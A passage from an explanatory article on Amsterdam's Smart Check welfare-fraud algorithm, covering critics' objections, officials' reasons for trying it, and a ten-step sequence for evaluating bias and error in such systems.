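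The city has since planned something similar for its human process. Groot Wassink announced a pilot in a letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*. The pilot would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to find out whether bias plays a role. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Annotatie voor wethouder Van Buren* (2024) shows that the letter was on a council committee's agenda in December 2024.

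### Whether the city should have tried

Some critics think the city should never have attempted Smart Check. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that correcting the bias by nationality could still leave migrant women worse off, and that fixing that problem could leave migrant women in certain postcodes worse off. The gap for parents widened after the reweighting, which suggests he was right to worry. He also questions whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. Measurement can't settle that question, and he would object just as much to a model with no residual loss.

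The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer features and drop age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to end the project, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Amnesty International wants a ban on risk profiling by governments (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

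The officials had reasons to try Smart Check. Bodaar said that needless investigations meant the city had "wrongly harassed people", and he wanted to check only those who needed it. De Koning saw the project as an experiment that the city could stop if it didn't work. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that abandoning it meant going back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city had also found to be biased in its own analysis.

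Berkers is right that the old process needs the same scrutiny. The council's 3 per cent figure also counts against investigating many people by any method, which caseworkers were already doing. But these points are better reasons to test a model than to use it on real applicants. The city could have first run Smart Check on ordinary incoming applications without acting on the results. It would have seen that the model flagged too many people before anyone had to hand over a bank statement.

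De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. None of the comparisons between Smart Check and caseworkers would have shown whether that was a better way to spend €535,000.

### A sequence for other systems

An evaluator can look for the source of loss in another system in this order, which puts the cheap checks first:

1. Write down what the system should achieve, and measure how well the old process does on the same points.
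2. For each party with influence, consider whether the fault would remain if that party had wanted what the principal wants. If it would disappear, deal with the conflict of interest first.
3. Compare the system with the old process when both select the same number of cases. If the system now does better, its threshold was at fault.
4. Draw a random sample of current cases, including ones the system passed over, and have people who can't see its scores judge them. Use this sample in the remaining steps, and keep part of it out of any retraining.
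5. Compare the system's results on the sample with its earlier test results. If the tests were much better, find out what they had in common with the training data.
6. Have two people independently relabel some training cases. If they often disagree with the recorded labels, or disagree more about one group, the labels are at fault.
7. Test the model on recent cases chosen in the same way as the training data. If it does well on these but badly on the random sample, the training data lacks relevant cases. If it does well only on old cases, the data is out of date.
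8. Retrain the model on the same data with other settings and seeds. If it does consistently better on the sample, the original settings were at fault. If the results vary widely between seeds, small differences between versions mean little.
9. Check whether the cases with positive labels are the ones that matter to the principal. If the model predicts the label well but selects the wrong cases, the objective is at fault. Train a second model on another target and examine the cases on which the two disagree.
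10. Repair the faults separately and then together, because their effects can overlap, and measure the result on new cases.
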